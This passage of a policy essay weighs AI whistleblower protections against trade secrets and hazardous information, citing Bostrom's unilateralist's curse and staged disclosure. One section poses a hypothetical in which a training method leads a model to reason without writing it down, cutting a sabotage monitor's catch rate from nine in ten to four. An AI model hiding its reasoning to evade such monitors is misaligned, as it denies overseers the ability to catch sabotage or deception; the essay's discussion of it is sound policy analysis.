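Publication destroys a trade secret. A company may win damages from the person who leaked it, but rivals who read it will still know the secret, and few employees could pay for the loss. Under the fourth principle, the company might have to give up even its claim for damages. Saunders reads the principle as covering trade secrets, and it sets no minimum level of danger. Taken literally, it could protect an employee who published a valuable training method to explain a minor bias in a model's answers, as long as other processes had failed.

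LawAI adds two arguments against laws that protect every disclosure about frontier models. Under such laws, a company could obtain a rival's weights and algorithmic secrets by hiring someone with access to them. Developers would also have less reason to invest in research if their breakthroughs soon reached competitors. Even a Transformer article sympathetic to whistleblowers says that executives "rightly fear" giving staff "carte blanche to release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing".

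### What is secret and what is merely embarrassing

Several things in an AI lab can be trade secrets because rivals would profit from knowing them:

- weights, which give whoever copies them a finished model without the cost of training it,
- training methods, such as ways to get a better model from the same computing power,
- data mixtures, meaning the sources a company trains on and their proportions,
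- unreleased plans, such as features, prices and launch dates, which lose most of their value at launch.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, calls model weights "high-value assets". Companies now also assert trade secret rights in model architectures and data-labelling methods, according to the *December Edition 2025* of Israel Desks, a lawyers' magazine. Research by the law professor Camilla Hrdy, described by the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy & Law, shows that companies like OpenAI also protect their models by contract, with terms of use meant to stop customers from working out how a model functions.

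Other facts would embarrass a company but not help a rival build a better model, for example that managers ignored a warning, cut a safety test from six weeks to one, or broke a public commitment. The company's lawyers could reply that such facts have economic value because a rival might use them in its sales pitch, but by that reasoning almost any misconduct would be a trade secret.

Failed experiments are a harder case. Knowing that an approach does not work saves a rival the money it would have spent trying it, and US law can protect such knowledge. A report that a company's main safety technique failed could therefore both embarrass the company and reveal a real trade secret.

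#### How the label spreads

Graves and Katyal (2021), in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, argue that companies increasingly use trade secret law for "open-ended concealment", well beyond its original purpose of protecting them from competitors. They write that companies have learned that calling embarrassing information a trade secret "can stall or silence calls for disclosure". According to a review on the legal website Jotwell, their examples include companies that tried to stop journalists and whistleblowers from reporting unflattering facts, and others that claimed secrecy for information about salaries, diversity and workplace injuries.

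A company can also blur the line between trade secrets and other confidential information without meaning to hide anything. IPWatchdog's *The Artificial Distinction Between Trade Secrets and ‘Confidential Information’* (2022) advises most organisations to treat "secret", "proprietary" and "confidential" as synonyms. This helps security because staff don't have to decide which documents deserve protection, but it also means an employee can't tell from the stamp on a memo whether it contains a trade secret. Staff and managers can also honestly disagree about what is sensitive, as OpenAI and the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner did over a document he had shared with outsiders before his dismissal in 2024.

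California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety framework and a report with each new model (METR, 2026), which makes some safety information harder to call secret. However, the act lets them redact trade secrets from these documents, which gives them another reason to apply that label broadly.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, explain why outsiders should not take trade secret labels at face value. They study algorithms that make decisions about people, such as loan applicants, and do not discuss leaks by staff. They argue that whoever designs or uses such an algorithm acts partly on the public's behalf, but may use secrecy to hide choices that serve their own interests. A company that has ignored a warning has the same conflict of interest when it decides whether the warning is a trade secret.

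One proposed remedy is to start by disclosing facts about how well a system works, such as its error rates, which don't reveal how it works. If those facts look bad, the company has to explain them and may have to disclose more. An evaluator's test scores are similar, because they show what a model can do without showing how to build it.

### How much the poaching and incentive arguments prove

The poaching argument works well against a law that protects all disclosures, which was LawAI's target, but it applies poorly to the fourth principle. A company that hires a rival's engineer to get a training method wants to keep the method to itself. The fourth principle wouldn't protect the engineer if she passed the method privately to her new employer. It protects only publication, which would give the method to every competitor.

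A company far behind the leader might want the leader's methods published, even if everyone else got them too. It could pay someone to find a "risk-related" reason for releasing them. The signers did not exclude paid disclosures, but a company adopting the principle could exclude them by copying the British rule against disclosure for personal gain.

Secrets can also move between labs without whistleblowing. xAI sued OpenAI for allegedly poaching its staff and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. In February 2026, federal judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit because xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI amended its complaint and lost again in June, this time without permission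 to try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Lin distinguished asking new hires about their past work from encouraging them to steal secrets.

These rulings suggest that last-resort disclosure would add little to what employees already take with them when they change jobs. But they also give companies a reason to resist the fourth principle. In Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, the litigator Sarah Tishler says that a company has to show that its rival received and used the secrets, and that even downloaded files are not enough. If suing the new employer is this difficult, the threat of suing the departing employee matters more. This concern is reasonable, but a company could keep all its claims over private transfers and give up only those over publication.

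The incentive argument is stronger because it applies whatever the motive for publishing. Its strength depends on how often staff would publish real secrets. Suppose a company expects a new training method to earn it $200 million before rivals catch up, and the fourth principle adds a 1 percent chance that someone publishes the method at the start. The expected loss is $2 million, which would hardly stop the research. If the added chance were 20 percent, the expected loss would be $40 million, and the company might well spend less on such methods.

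Secrecy is also only one way companies profit from research. Cofone and Strandburg list others, including patents, copyright and the advantage of being first to market. They add that trade secret law never promised permanent protection, since competitors may invent the same thing independently or work it out from the product. But they warn that companies deploy some algorithms in ways that make them nearly impossible to reverse engineer. The same is probably true of many training methods, which customers never see. A leak would therefore cost an AI company more than it would cost many manufacturers, but the company may also have a longer monopoly than it needs to recover its investment.

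### What the evaluator would have to reveal

The evaluator whose managers overruled her warning about network break-ins holds four items. The table considers only their commercial value.

| Item | Is it a trade secret? | Does the warning need it? | Would a redacted version do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo recording the managers' decision | Mostly not | Yes, if the company denies the story | Yes, without product plans or technical details |
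| Test scores | Arguably, until the launch | At least the main result | Yes, without the test questions |
| Prompts | Possibly | Only for experts who want to check the finding | Yes, a general description is enough for the public |
| Training recipe | Yes | No | She can leave it out altogether |

The memo might mention a feature or a launch date that competitors would like to know. She can black out these details, which will be worth little in three weeks, but the company can then accuse her of hiding the context. She can't fully solve this by showing a journalist the whole memo in confidence, since that is already an unauthorised disclosure.

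The scores also lose most of their commercial value at launch, when rivals can test the model themselves. The test questions may stay valuable longer, because developing a good test is expensive and a published one becomes less useful once other models have trained on it. She can report how many break-ins the model helped a novice complete without publishing the questions.

A company whose staff spent months finding the prompts could reasonably argue that they are a trade secret, because a rival could use them to test and repair its own models.

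Bommasani and colleagues point out that publishing what a developer's competitors already know weakens its competitive position little or not at all. If rival models give attackers the same help, the company can hardly argue that the scores an employee discloses are a commercial secret. But their advice is about what governments should require companies to publish, and a regulator can ask several companies what they know. An employee acting alone often has to guess what competitors know.

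An earlier case shows that a warning may need little technical detail. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 law review article, discusses Christopher Wylie, formerly of the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. Wylie revealed a scheme to harvest about 50 million Facebook profiles and target their owners with political advertisements. He risked liability for breaching his NDAs. Federal inquiries followed his disclosure, and people could understand the allegation without seeing the firm's code. Katyal argues that whistleblower protection can counterbalance the secrecy trade secret law gives companies' algorithms.

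The objection is weak in the evaluator's case because the only clear trade secret she has is the training recipe, which she has no reason to publish.

### When the secret is itself the danger

Consider a researcher at the same company who works on monitoring. The company's monitor reads the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts, and looks for signs of sabotage or deception. A new training method makes the next model cheaper and more capable, but the model now does much of its reasoning without writing it down. Managers decide to use the method anyway. If the company's other channels fail, the researcher could tell the public any of the following:

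1. The next model is much harder to monitor, and managers know this.
2. The monitor used to catch nine in ten planted acts of sabotage, and now catches four.
3. The company has trained the model to reason mostly without writing anything down.
4. The full training method.

Rivals can learn almost nothing about how to build a model from the first two statements. But the company can answer that it has other safeguards, and outsiders will struggle to judge who is right. The third statement lets independent experts assess the danger and ask whether other labs are taking the same approach. Those labs would also learn that the approach works, which may help them a great deal even without the details. Publishing the full method would let them copy it, so the danger would probably spread.

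The difficult choice is whether to protect the third statement, because it reveals something of real commercial value and the warning is much less useful without it.

The signers' rule against releasing confidential information "unnecessarily" clearly forbids publishing the full method, as it does the evaluator's training recipe, but it doesn't settle whether the researcher may describe the method in general terms. She could reasonably argue that experts need the description to assess the danger, while the company could reasonably reply that the first two statements are enough to alert the public. She has to decide before she publishes, so nobody can correct a mistake in time.

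A confidential report avoids much of this problem. Bommasani and colleagues think companies can share sensitive commercial information with the government at little risk if the government keeps it secure. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on a draft of their report, makes the same case for a designated office. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* proposes letting AI whistleblowers share potential trade secrets with oversight bodies. The researcher could give officials the full method if Congress widened the trade secret immunity to allow it.

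Confidential reports can even protect a company's secrets. LawAI notes that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover warnings about security weaknesses that could let foreign countries or criminals steal model weights or algorithmic secrets. An employee who reported such a weakness to an official would help her employer prevent the theft.

Saunders, who expects fair and responsive channels to make publication unnecessary, also warns against misusing them. One misuse he describes is an employee discussing unrelated intellectual property on a whistleblower form in the hope that it will leak. A journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers recalls in Transformer that almost all of them tried an official channel before approaching the media or legislators. This is one journalist's experience, but it suggests that a company can greatly reduce the risk of leaks by answering concerns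 properly. Some risk remains, because a fair process will sometimes reject a warning that the employee still believes, and a single publication is enough to destroy a trade secret.

### A trade secret exception to the fourth principle

A company could limit its exposure by adding to the fourth principle a condition from the third principle of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that trade secrets be "appropriately protected". Some companies might find the fourth principle easier to accept with this condition.

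But if a company simply copied the condition, the fourth principle would add little to the third on Saunders's reading. Employees would also have to predict what a court would call a trade secret, and a company could exploit their uncertainty by labelling an embarrassing memo a trade secret. The monitoring researcher would probably lose protection for the third statement, even though it would give experts more information than any other form of public warning.

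Campaigners for whistleblower protection have not agreed on whether it should cover public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues proposed their right to public disclosure in July 2026. That same month, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, advised against protecting public disclosure in the United States at all, because they considered such protection unprecedented there. Koch co-wrote both documents. Neither discusses an exception limited to trade secrets.

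In *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*, Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan (2025) consider context-specific limits the most viable way to restrain trade secrecy for now. A company could apply this by listing what staff may never publish, such as weights, source code, detailed training methods, exact data mixtures and suppliers' trade secrets. It would also promise not to treat safety test results, management decisions or the existence of a danger as trade secrets, however the documents were labelled. To punish someone, it would have to prove that they had released something on the list.

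The evaluator would lose nothing she needs under this exception. The monitoring researcher could publish the first two statements once the other processes had failed. Before describing the method in general terms, she would have to give the details to a secure government office or expert body and allow it a fixed time to act. If that body did nothing, the company could still lose part of its lead over competitors. The researcher could never publish the full method, so outsiders would sometimes be unable to verify a correct warning.

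## The objection that it releases hazardous information

Leaking some of what AI companies keep secret could help someone kill people, not just cost the company money. OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam objected to the right-to-warn letter because of this danger and the letter's effect on trust inside the labs. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, Achiam wrote that disclosing frontier labs' confidential information "can be outright dangerous", even with good intentions. He thought the letter would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will". He said whistleblower protection had to exist in some form, but he would have asked only for the freedom to discuss risks without disclosing confidential material.

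LawAI supports AI whistleblower laws but sees a similar danger in drafting them too broadly. If a law protected people who published details of a model's dangerous capabilities, criminals or foreign powers might find it easier to replicate those capabilities.

### How the harm differs from a commercial loss

Hazardous information is information that would help someone cause serious harm if it became public, whatever its commercial value. A company that adopts the fourth principle accepts a risk to its own secrets, but it cannot accept a risk on behalf of a hospital whose network an attacker breaks into with leaked prompts. A patient's death is also irreversible, while the company might recover from its loss by winning damages or making its next discovery.

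The evaluator's most convincing evidence is her prompts, but they would also help anyone who typed them in to get hazardous information. Whistleblowers' evidence does not usually carry this risk. A nurse who proves that a care home is short of staff, for example, does not help anyone else to neglect patients.

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

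| Type of hazard | Bostrom's example | The evaluator's case |
|---|---|---|
| Data: specific details create the risk | The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen | The prompts |
| Idea: a general idea is enough, without the details | Using a fission reaction to make a bomb | A description of how the prompts get round the model's safeguards |
| Attention: pointing to a promising option creates the risk, even if the facts are already known | Public concern about viral attacks, which suggests to an enemy that viruses make good weapons | The news that this model is unusually good at break-ins |

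Even a one-sentence warning therefore carries some risk. The risk is small before the launch, because attackers cannot use the model yet and the warning may persuade the company to delay the release. After the launch, attackers can learn from the same sentence which model to try. This is another reason not to make the evaluator wait for a reply deadline that falls nine days after the launch.

Suppressing a warning can draw attention too. Bostrom notes that an enemy who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. If a company sued an employee over a vague warning, the lawsuit might interest attackers more than the warning did.

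Bostrom also distinguishes information that strengthens an enemy from information that strengthens a business rival. The right-to-warn signers provided only for information that strengthens a rival. Saunders puts trade secrets, which help others replicate a system, in their own category, but he has no category for information that is dangerous in other ways. Nobody can rebuild a model from a few prompts, so on his definitions the prompts are ordinary confidential information. The third principle would then let the evaluator publish them without trying any other channel first, so Achiam's objection applies to the third principle as well as the fourth.

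### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning people can release hazardous information even if most of those who know it would keep it secret. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think it too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Something similar happened with the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Then staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced it together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy did more harm than good.

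In Bostrom and colleagues' mathematical model, several people each estimate an action's value to society, with random, independent errors, and each person acts if her own estimate is positive. Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value one standard deviation of the error below zero. Each person then has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. With four people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50 percent. This can happen even if nobody has a selfish motive and the group's average judgement is sound, because the most optimistic person decides the outcome.

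More generally, if each of n people has a probability p of wrongly publishing something, the chance of at least one wrongful release is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose 500 employees know a hazardous detail and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly publishing it:

- With no other safeguard, the chance of a release is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 percent.
- If earlier channels stop nine in ten of these errors, it is 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 5 percent.

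A company could get the second result without any reporting channel by telling only 50 people instead of 500.

These figures are illustrative, and the formula holds only if people make mistakes independently. Staff at one company read the same documents and talk to each other, so they will often be right or wrong together. This makes a release less likely for a given p. In the extreme case where either all 500 make the mistake or none does, the chance is only 0.1 percent. But the 5 percent figure applies only if a working channel exists, and on a literal reading of the letter, no leading AI company has an adequate one.

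Only the risk that the fourth principle adds should count against it, because employees can leak information without it. Nobody knows the real numbers, but if the promise doubled each person's risk of a wrongful release from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000, the overall risk would rise from about 22 to 39 percent. The principle would then account for about 17 of those 39 percentage points.

#### The true warning that nobody makes

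People can also make the opposite error and stay silent about a real danger. Suppose five people know that managers have wrongly overruled a safety warning, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of telling the public. The chance that nobody does is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent.

In the model, a beneficial action is very likely to happen because one willing person is enough. But the model assumes that people act whenever they think it would do good, and an employee who could lose $700,000 may not. People also wait for each other. Mark MacGann, a former Uber executive, delayed blowing the whistle for many months because he hoped other worried colleagues would step forward first, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

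Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one person can block something. If a warning has to pass through five people to reach the board, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly stopping it, it has a 41 percent chance of never arriving. Extra layers of internal review therefore reduce dangerous leaks but also block good warnings. Saunders's proposal to send each report to all its recipients at once avoids this problem.

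Bostrom and colleagues advise people in such situations to be more cautious than their own judgement suggests. In one version of their model, someone who is the only person able to act should do so if her estimate of the value of acting is above zero. If four people can act, each should do so only if her estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. The evaluator could apply this by asking why colleagues who have seen the same results have not gone public. But she can learn little from their silence if they are afraid of losing their jobs. If the company credibly promised not to retaliate, she would have more reason to treat their silence as evidence that she was wrong.

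Hazardous information is usually separate from the information the public needs. Hundreds of engineers may know a dangerous technique, while only a handful know that managers ignored a warning about it. A good rule would make it easy to disclose that the managers ignored the warning, but hard to publish the technique.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have themselves shown how to warn the public without explaining how to cause the harm. In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and restricted access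 to the findings. They also told the public to move faster to newer encryption standards that do not share the weaknesses.

Anthropic had been more open in July, when it described two other cryptographic attacks in detail. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither affected any system in use. An employee could likewise ask whether the details would expose something people now rely on.

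People had good reasons to believe the December warning. Two rival companies had made the discoveries independently, and both were bringing forward expensive upgrades of their own systems to the first half of 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had also vouched for the discovery two days earlier. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) quotes the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, telling journalists that the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid". He refused to name the algorithms.

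The secrecy still did harm. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes how people online filled the information vacuum with increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from becoming vulnerable. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared, and traces the confusion partly to seemingly mixed messages from the government and the industry. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) had called for upgrades to speed up immediately, while a separate official statement the same day denied any "immediate and widespread threat".

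Outsiders also tried to work out what the companies were hiding. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged. He inferred that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Whether or not he is right, advice on how to protect oneself can reveal where the weakness lies. An employee who leaves out the method should check whether the rest of her warning reveals it.

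#### Whether anyone would believe a lone employee

Suppose a researcher at one of the companies had gone public alone a month earlier, saying that her employer's model had found a weakness in cryptography then in use, but that she could not safely say which algorithm or how. Suppose also that no government had confirmed this and the company had declined to comment. Rumours about AI and encryption were already circulating that autumn, and most people would probably have treated her claim as another rumour.

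A company can prove some claims by demonstration. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys. More subtle results need expert checking. Handing over the code would reveal the method, but a company could instead forge a digital signature on a message that a sceptic had chosen. But the evaluator could demonstrate the break-ins to outsiders only by giving them access to an unreleased model, a far more serious breach than leaking a memo.

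The memo is the evaluator's best substitute. It shows that people at the company who had seen the evidence accepted that the danger was real, and a journalist can check that it is genuine without learning how the attack works. Achiam's alternative, discussing risk without confidential material, would not be enough, because the memo and the fact that the company's own tests found a danger are both confidential. Without them, the evaluator could offer only her opinion, which the company could easily dismiss.

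### Other ways to warn without the details

#### An independent body that vouches for the concern

Whitehouse's statement to journalists had much the same form as the general public warning that Saunders wants an independent organisation to be able to give. Such an organisation would solve most of the evaluator's problem, because it could run her prompts in private and tell the public only whether she was right.

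The body would have to be free to speak, and people would have to trust it. Soghoian understands that the outside experts who know about the cryptographic weaknesses are sworn to secrecy. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and to have its civilian standards agency speak for it instead of the NSA. An agency that might want to exploit a danger is a poor judge of whether the public should hear about it. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and Soghoian asks whether it already knew about the weaknesses.

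#### Third Opinion

The evaluator could also test her judgement before accusing anyone. The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs Third Opinion, a service for people working on frontier AI that grew out of conversations with more than 50 people in the field. According to *Launching Third Opinion*, the organisation's founders wanted to help insiders find out whether their worries were justified and to avoid "boy who cried wolf" situations. They say Third Opinion is not a whistleblowing service.

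AIWI's *Third Opinion* explains the process:

1. The insider sends a question anonymously through the Tor network, leaving out anything confidential or anything that identifies her or her employer.
2. AIWI helps her to refine the question and choose independent experts.
3. The experts agree to keep the question confidential before they see it.
4. AIWI passes on their answers and any follow-up questions.
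5. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

In AIWI's worked example, an employee called Tom worries that his lab does not publish its model evaluations. He first asks whether it should. AIWI helps him ask instead which considerations should decide the matter and what other leading labs have done. AIWI gathers the answers over three weeks, and Tom uses them to argue within the company for a change of policy.

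The evaluator might ask how much a model can help an unskilled attacker before its developer should delay the launch. The answers could show her that she was overreacting, or give her better arguments for the board. But the experts could not check her test results. If they took as long as they did with Tom's question, their answers would arrive on launch day. AIWI says it can try to get answers faster, but does not guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right. She should ask as soon as the first worrying results come in, before her managers decide.

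If she is still worried afterwards, AIWI can connect her with specialist organisations she can speak to under legal privilege. Where the law allows, it can also introduce the experts to those organisations.

#### A second insider

Psst, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, offers another check on individual error. Insiders can deposit information in its encrypted "safe" and wait for a match with someone else's, as AIWI's *Psst* describes. Psst's lawyers contact them only after a match, to ask whether they want advice. Insiders can also choose to talk to a lawyer immediately.

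Requiring two insiders to agree before anything is made public would greatly reduce wrongful releases. If each of 500 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly releasing information, the chance that at least two do so is about 9 percent, compared with 39 percent for at least one. But the rule would also suppress true warnings. If five people know about the managers' decision and each has a 10 percent chance of speaking, the rule cuts the chance of a warning from 41 to 8 percent. It therefore makes sense for dangerous details but not for the managers' decision to ignore them. A safe may also make people more willing to speak, since they can find out that they are not alone before they take any risk.

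#### Journalists

A good editor can check that a memo is genuine, ask the company for its side and cut details that readers do not need. But journalists face the unilateralist's curse too. Bostrom and colleagues note that if several outlets have the same sensitive information, any one of them can make it public. Staff at *The Progressive* deliberately released the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, so an employee cannot assume that every editor will be more cautious than she is.

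The evaluator should therefore take the memo to one outlet she trusts and not give the prompts to any outlet. Journalists and lawyers who want technical advice can use Third Opinion.

#### Staged disclosure

Security researchers who find a flaw in software commonly tell its maker first and allow a fixed period, often 90 days, for a repair. They publish the details afterwards. The deadline gives the maker a reason to act, and the later publication lets others check the finding and learn from it. The evaluator could release her information in similar stages:

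1. On day 0, she gives her full evidence, including the prompts, to the company's reporting channel and to an official body that can receive it lawfully and keep it secure.
2. On day 18, if nobody has acted, she tells the public that the company's tests found a serious danger and that managers plan to launch anyway. She releases the memo if the company denies it.
3. Once the company has fixed the problem, independent experts publish a general account of what went wrong.
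4. The prompts become public only when they no longer work on any widely used model, which may be never.

The last stage differs from normal software practice because some AI dangers, such as those from published weights, have no quick repair. Cryptography also takes years to replace, and Martin reports that Britain's deadline for replacing it in its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. So a deadline should trigger the warning, but hazardous details should stay private until the danger has gone.

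### Whether the letter answers the charge

Achiam exaggerated when he wrote of "carte blanche", because the fourth principle limits what staff may publish and when. Mowshowitz also thinks the principle is "not at all carte blanche", but writes that any sane version would strongly warn employees that they had better be right and not reveal more than they need to.

But Achiam was right about the central danger, because none of these limits reliably keeps hazardous information secret. Where no adequate process exists, employees may go public on their own judgement. The word "unnecessarily" also limits disclosure to what is needed for the warning, regardless of how much harm that information could do. If the company denies the evaluator's story and outside experts want to test it, she could honestly conclude that publishing the prompts has become necessary.

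Excluding classified information, as one proposed amendment to US law would, does not solve this problem, since most of what AI companies know is not classified. The fourth principle needs an exception of its own, which could read:

> This promise does not protect publishing hazardous information. Information is hazardous if its specific details would help someone cause death, serious injury or major disruption to essential services substantially more than public sources already do. Employees may still say that a danger exists, how serious it is, and what the company knew and decided. They may give the details in confidence to an independent body named in this policy and ask it whether a planned disclosure is hazardous. The body will answer within three working days. In a dispute, the company must prove that the information was hazardous and that a competent person in the employee's position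 would have known this.

The exception covers only "specific details", which deliberately excludes attention hazards, where a disclosure merely draws attackers' attention to a danger. Attackers could learn something from almost any warning, so a broader exception would let a company block almost all warnings. For the same reason, the company must prove that the exception applies, and labelling a memo "hazardous" is not enough.

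The exception depends on what a competent person would have known, not on what the employee sincerely believed, because the unilateralist's curse comes from sincere mistakes. An employee who is unsure can ask the independent body. If the body wrongly tells her that the disclosure is safe, she should keep her protection.

Unlike the rest of the fourth principle, the exception would not depend on whether other processes had failed or an independent body existed. If there were no safe recipient for the information, an employee would be justified in warning the public, but not in publishing instructions. Someone convinced that only full publication could prevent a disaster could still publish, but without the company's promise not to retaliate.

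The evaluator could still publish the memo and her main test result. She should leave out a breakdown of the results by type of attack, because attackers would learn from it what to try first.

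## Effects on trust inside the labs, and the warnings made since 2024

Achiam also objected that the letter would damage trust between colleagues. In the statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Achiam describes an unwritten bargain in which staff at the leading labs kept their companies' secrets and were always free to worry aloud about catastrophe. He says lab leaders supported this freedom despite pressures against it. He predicted that if safety researchers reserved the right to publish, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive discussions.

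Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, knowing that she might delay or stop the launch. She said they didn't want to launch if there was a serious problem and trusted her to be reasonable.

Askell's reply shows that a company doesn't have to exclude someone who can obstruct a launch. But her colleagues risked only a delay, which the company itself would decide on. Under the fourth principle, they would also risk having the meeting reported in the press. Mowshowitz thinks that arguing against an unsafe launch internally is part of the job, but that breaking confidentiality needs a much stronger reason. Achiam could accept everything Askell said and still expect product teams to fear publication.

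The bargain may also have given staff less freedom than he described. Mowshowitz doubted that secrecy was the only limit on what they could say, because OpenAI staff who spoke in public didn't seem free to express views close to his own. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish.

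### The fallback as an incentive

According to Mowshowitz, Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, another signer, defended the fourth principle by arguing that it was meant to lead to a procedure for raising concerns that people would actually use. He adds that OpenAI, at least, would probably not create one unless it faced consequences for failing to do so.

A simple model shows when this could work. Let C be the yearly cost of a working channel, p the probability that an employee publishes confidential information in a given year without one, and D the damage to the company if she does. If the channel would prevent every such disclosure, it pays for itself when

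C < p × D

Suppose the channel costs $5 million a year and a disclosure would cost the company $200 million.

- Without the fourth principle, fear keeps p at 1 percent. The expected loss is $2 million a year, so the company doesn't build the channel.
- With the principle, p rises to 5 percent. The expected loss is $10 million, so the company builds it.

The company changes its mind when p reaches 2.5 percent.

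The company could also reduce the expected loss without a channel, by setting up a hotline that reassures some staff but never affects a launch, or by keeping safety staff out of launch discussions, as Achiam predicted. A channel with real influence will also delay some launches. The table compares these options with the principle in force, assuming that a delay costs $40 million and happens once every four years.

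| Option | Yearly cost | Disclosures prevented | Expected loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working channel, if it never delays a launch | $5 million | 80% | $8 million | $3 million |
| Working channel, including delays | $15 million | 80% | $8 million | −$7 million |
| Hotline with no influence on launches | $1 million | 30% | $3 million | $2 million |
| Keeping safety staff out of launch discussions | $2 million | 60% | $6 million | $4 million |

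On these invented figures, the company does what Achiam predicted. The result depends heavily on the $2 million cost of exclusion, which represents the mistakes product teams make without safety staff present. If that cost were $4 million, a channel that caused no delays would be the better choice. Askell's reply in effect argues that the cost is high, because her colleagues wanted to hear about serious problems before a launch. Exclusion also works better against advisers than against the evaluator, since a company can hardly hide test results from the person who produces them.

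Delays are a bigger problem for Saunders and Ziegler. A channel is of little use to the evaluator if it never delays a launch, but delays may do the company more harm than the leaks the channel prevents. The company would then prefer the hotline, which is why the signers' demand for a process that reaches regulators and outside experts matters so much.

The model also leaves out the company's decision to adopt the principle. Before adopting it, the company expects to lose $2 million a year. Afterwards, even with a channel that causes no delays, it pays $5 million for the channel and still expects to lose $2 million from disclosures that the channel doesn't prevent. A company that cared only about these sums would never adopt the principle. The incentive can work only if a law, or pressure from staff and the public, makes the company accept the risk of disclosure.

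Some other omitted factors would strengthen the case for the channel. D includes only the company's own losses, so it leaves out the harm to patients if attackers break into a hospital. The company also gains from learning about its mistakes early, and it can lower p by giving its staff less to complain about.

### Mowshowitz's alternative

Mowshowitz's honour system, under which employees break the rules in an emergency and accept the consequences, is only a fallback. He first wants companies to implement the first three principles properly and the government to provide an authority that can hear concerns in confidence. If that fails, he thinks an employee has a duty to warn rather than a right, and others may choose to soften the consequences afterwards.

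Mowshowitz's approach would largely preserve Achiam's bargain. Product teams already know that a colleague might leak in an emergency, and a company that made no new promise would not make a leak more likely. But the approach would leave p near 1 percent in the example, so the company would have no commercial reason to pay for a working channel. Mowshowitz would rely on outside pressure and regulation instead, but Congress had not passed an AI whistleblower law by the end of September 2026.

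His model of such conduct is Kokotajlo, who took a stand and accepted the consequences. But Kokotajlo risked his equity to be free to criticise OpenAI and, as Mowshowitz notes, revealed no confidential information. His case is good evidence that some people will make large sacrifices to speak, but he didn't face the harder choice of whether to publish secrets.

### How the labs have treated people who raised concerns

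| Case | Channel | Confidential information released | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Memo to board members; separate document to outside researchers | Disputed | Dismissal, for disputed reasons |
| Complaint about OpenAI, 2024 | The SEC | OpenAI's agreements, to the regulator | Press coverage and questions from senators |
| William Saunders, formerly OpenAI, 2024 | Public Senate testimony | General description of past security weaknesses | No known penalty |
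| Safety executive, OpenAI, January 2026 | Objections inside the company | None reported | Dismissal, for disputed reasons |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Resignation and public post | None apparent | Worldwide attention and political hearings |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Resignation and magazine essay | None apparent | Public reply from OpenAI |

#### Aschenbrenner's memo

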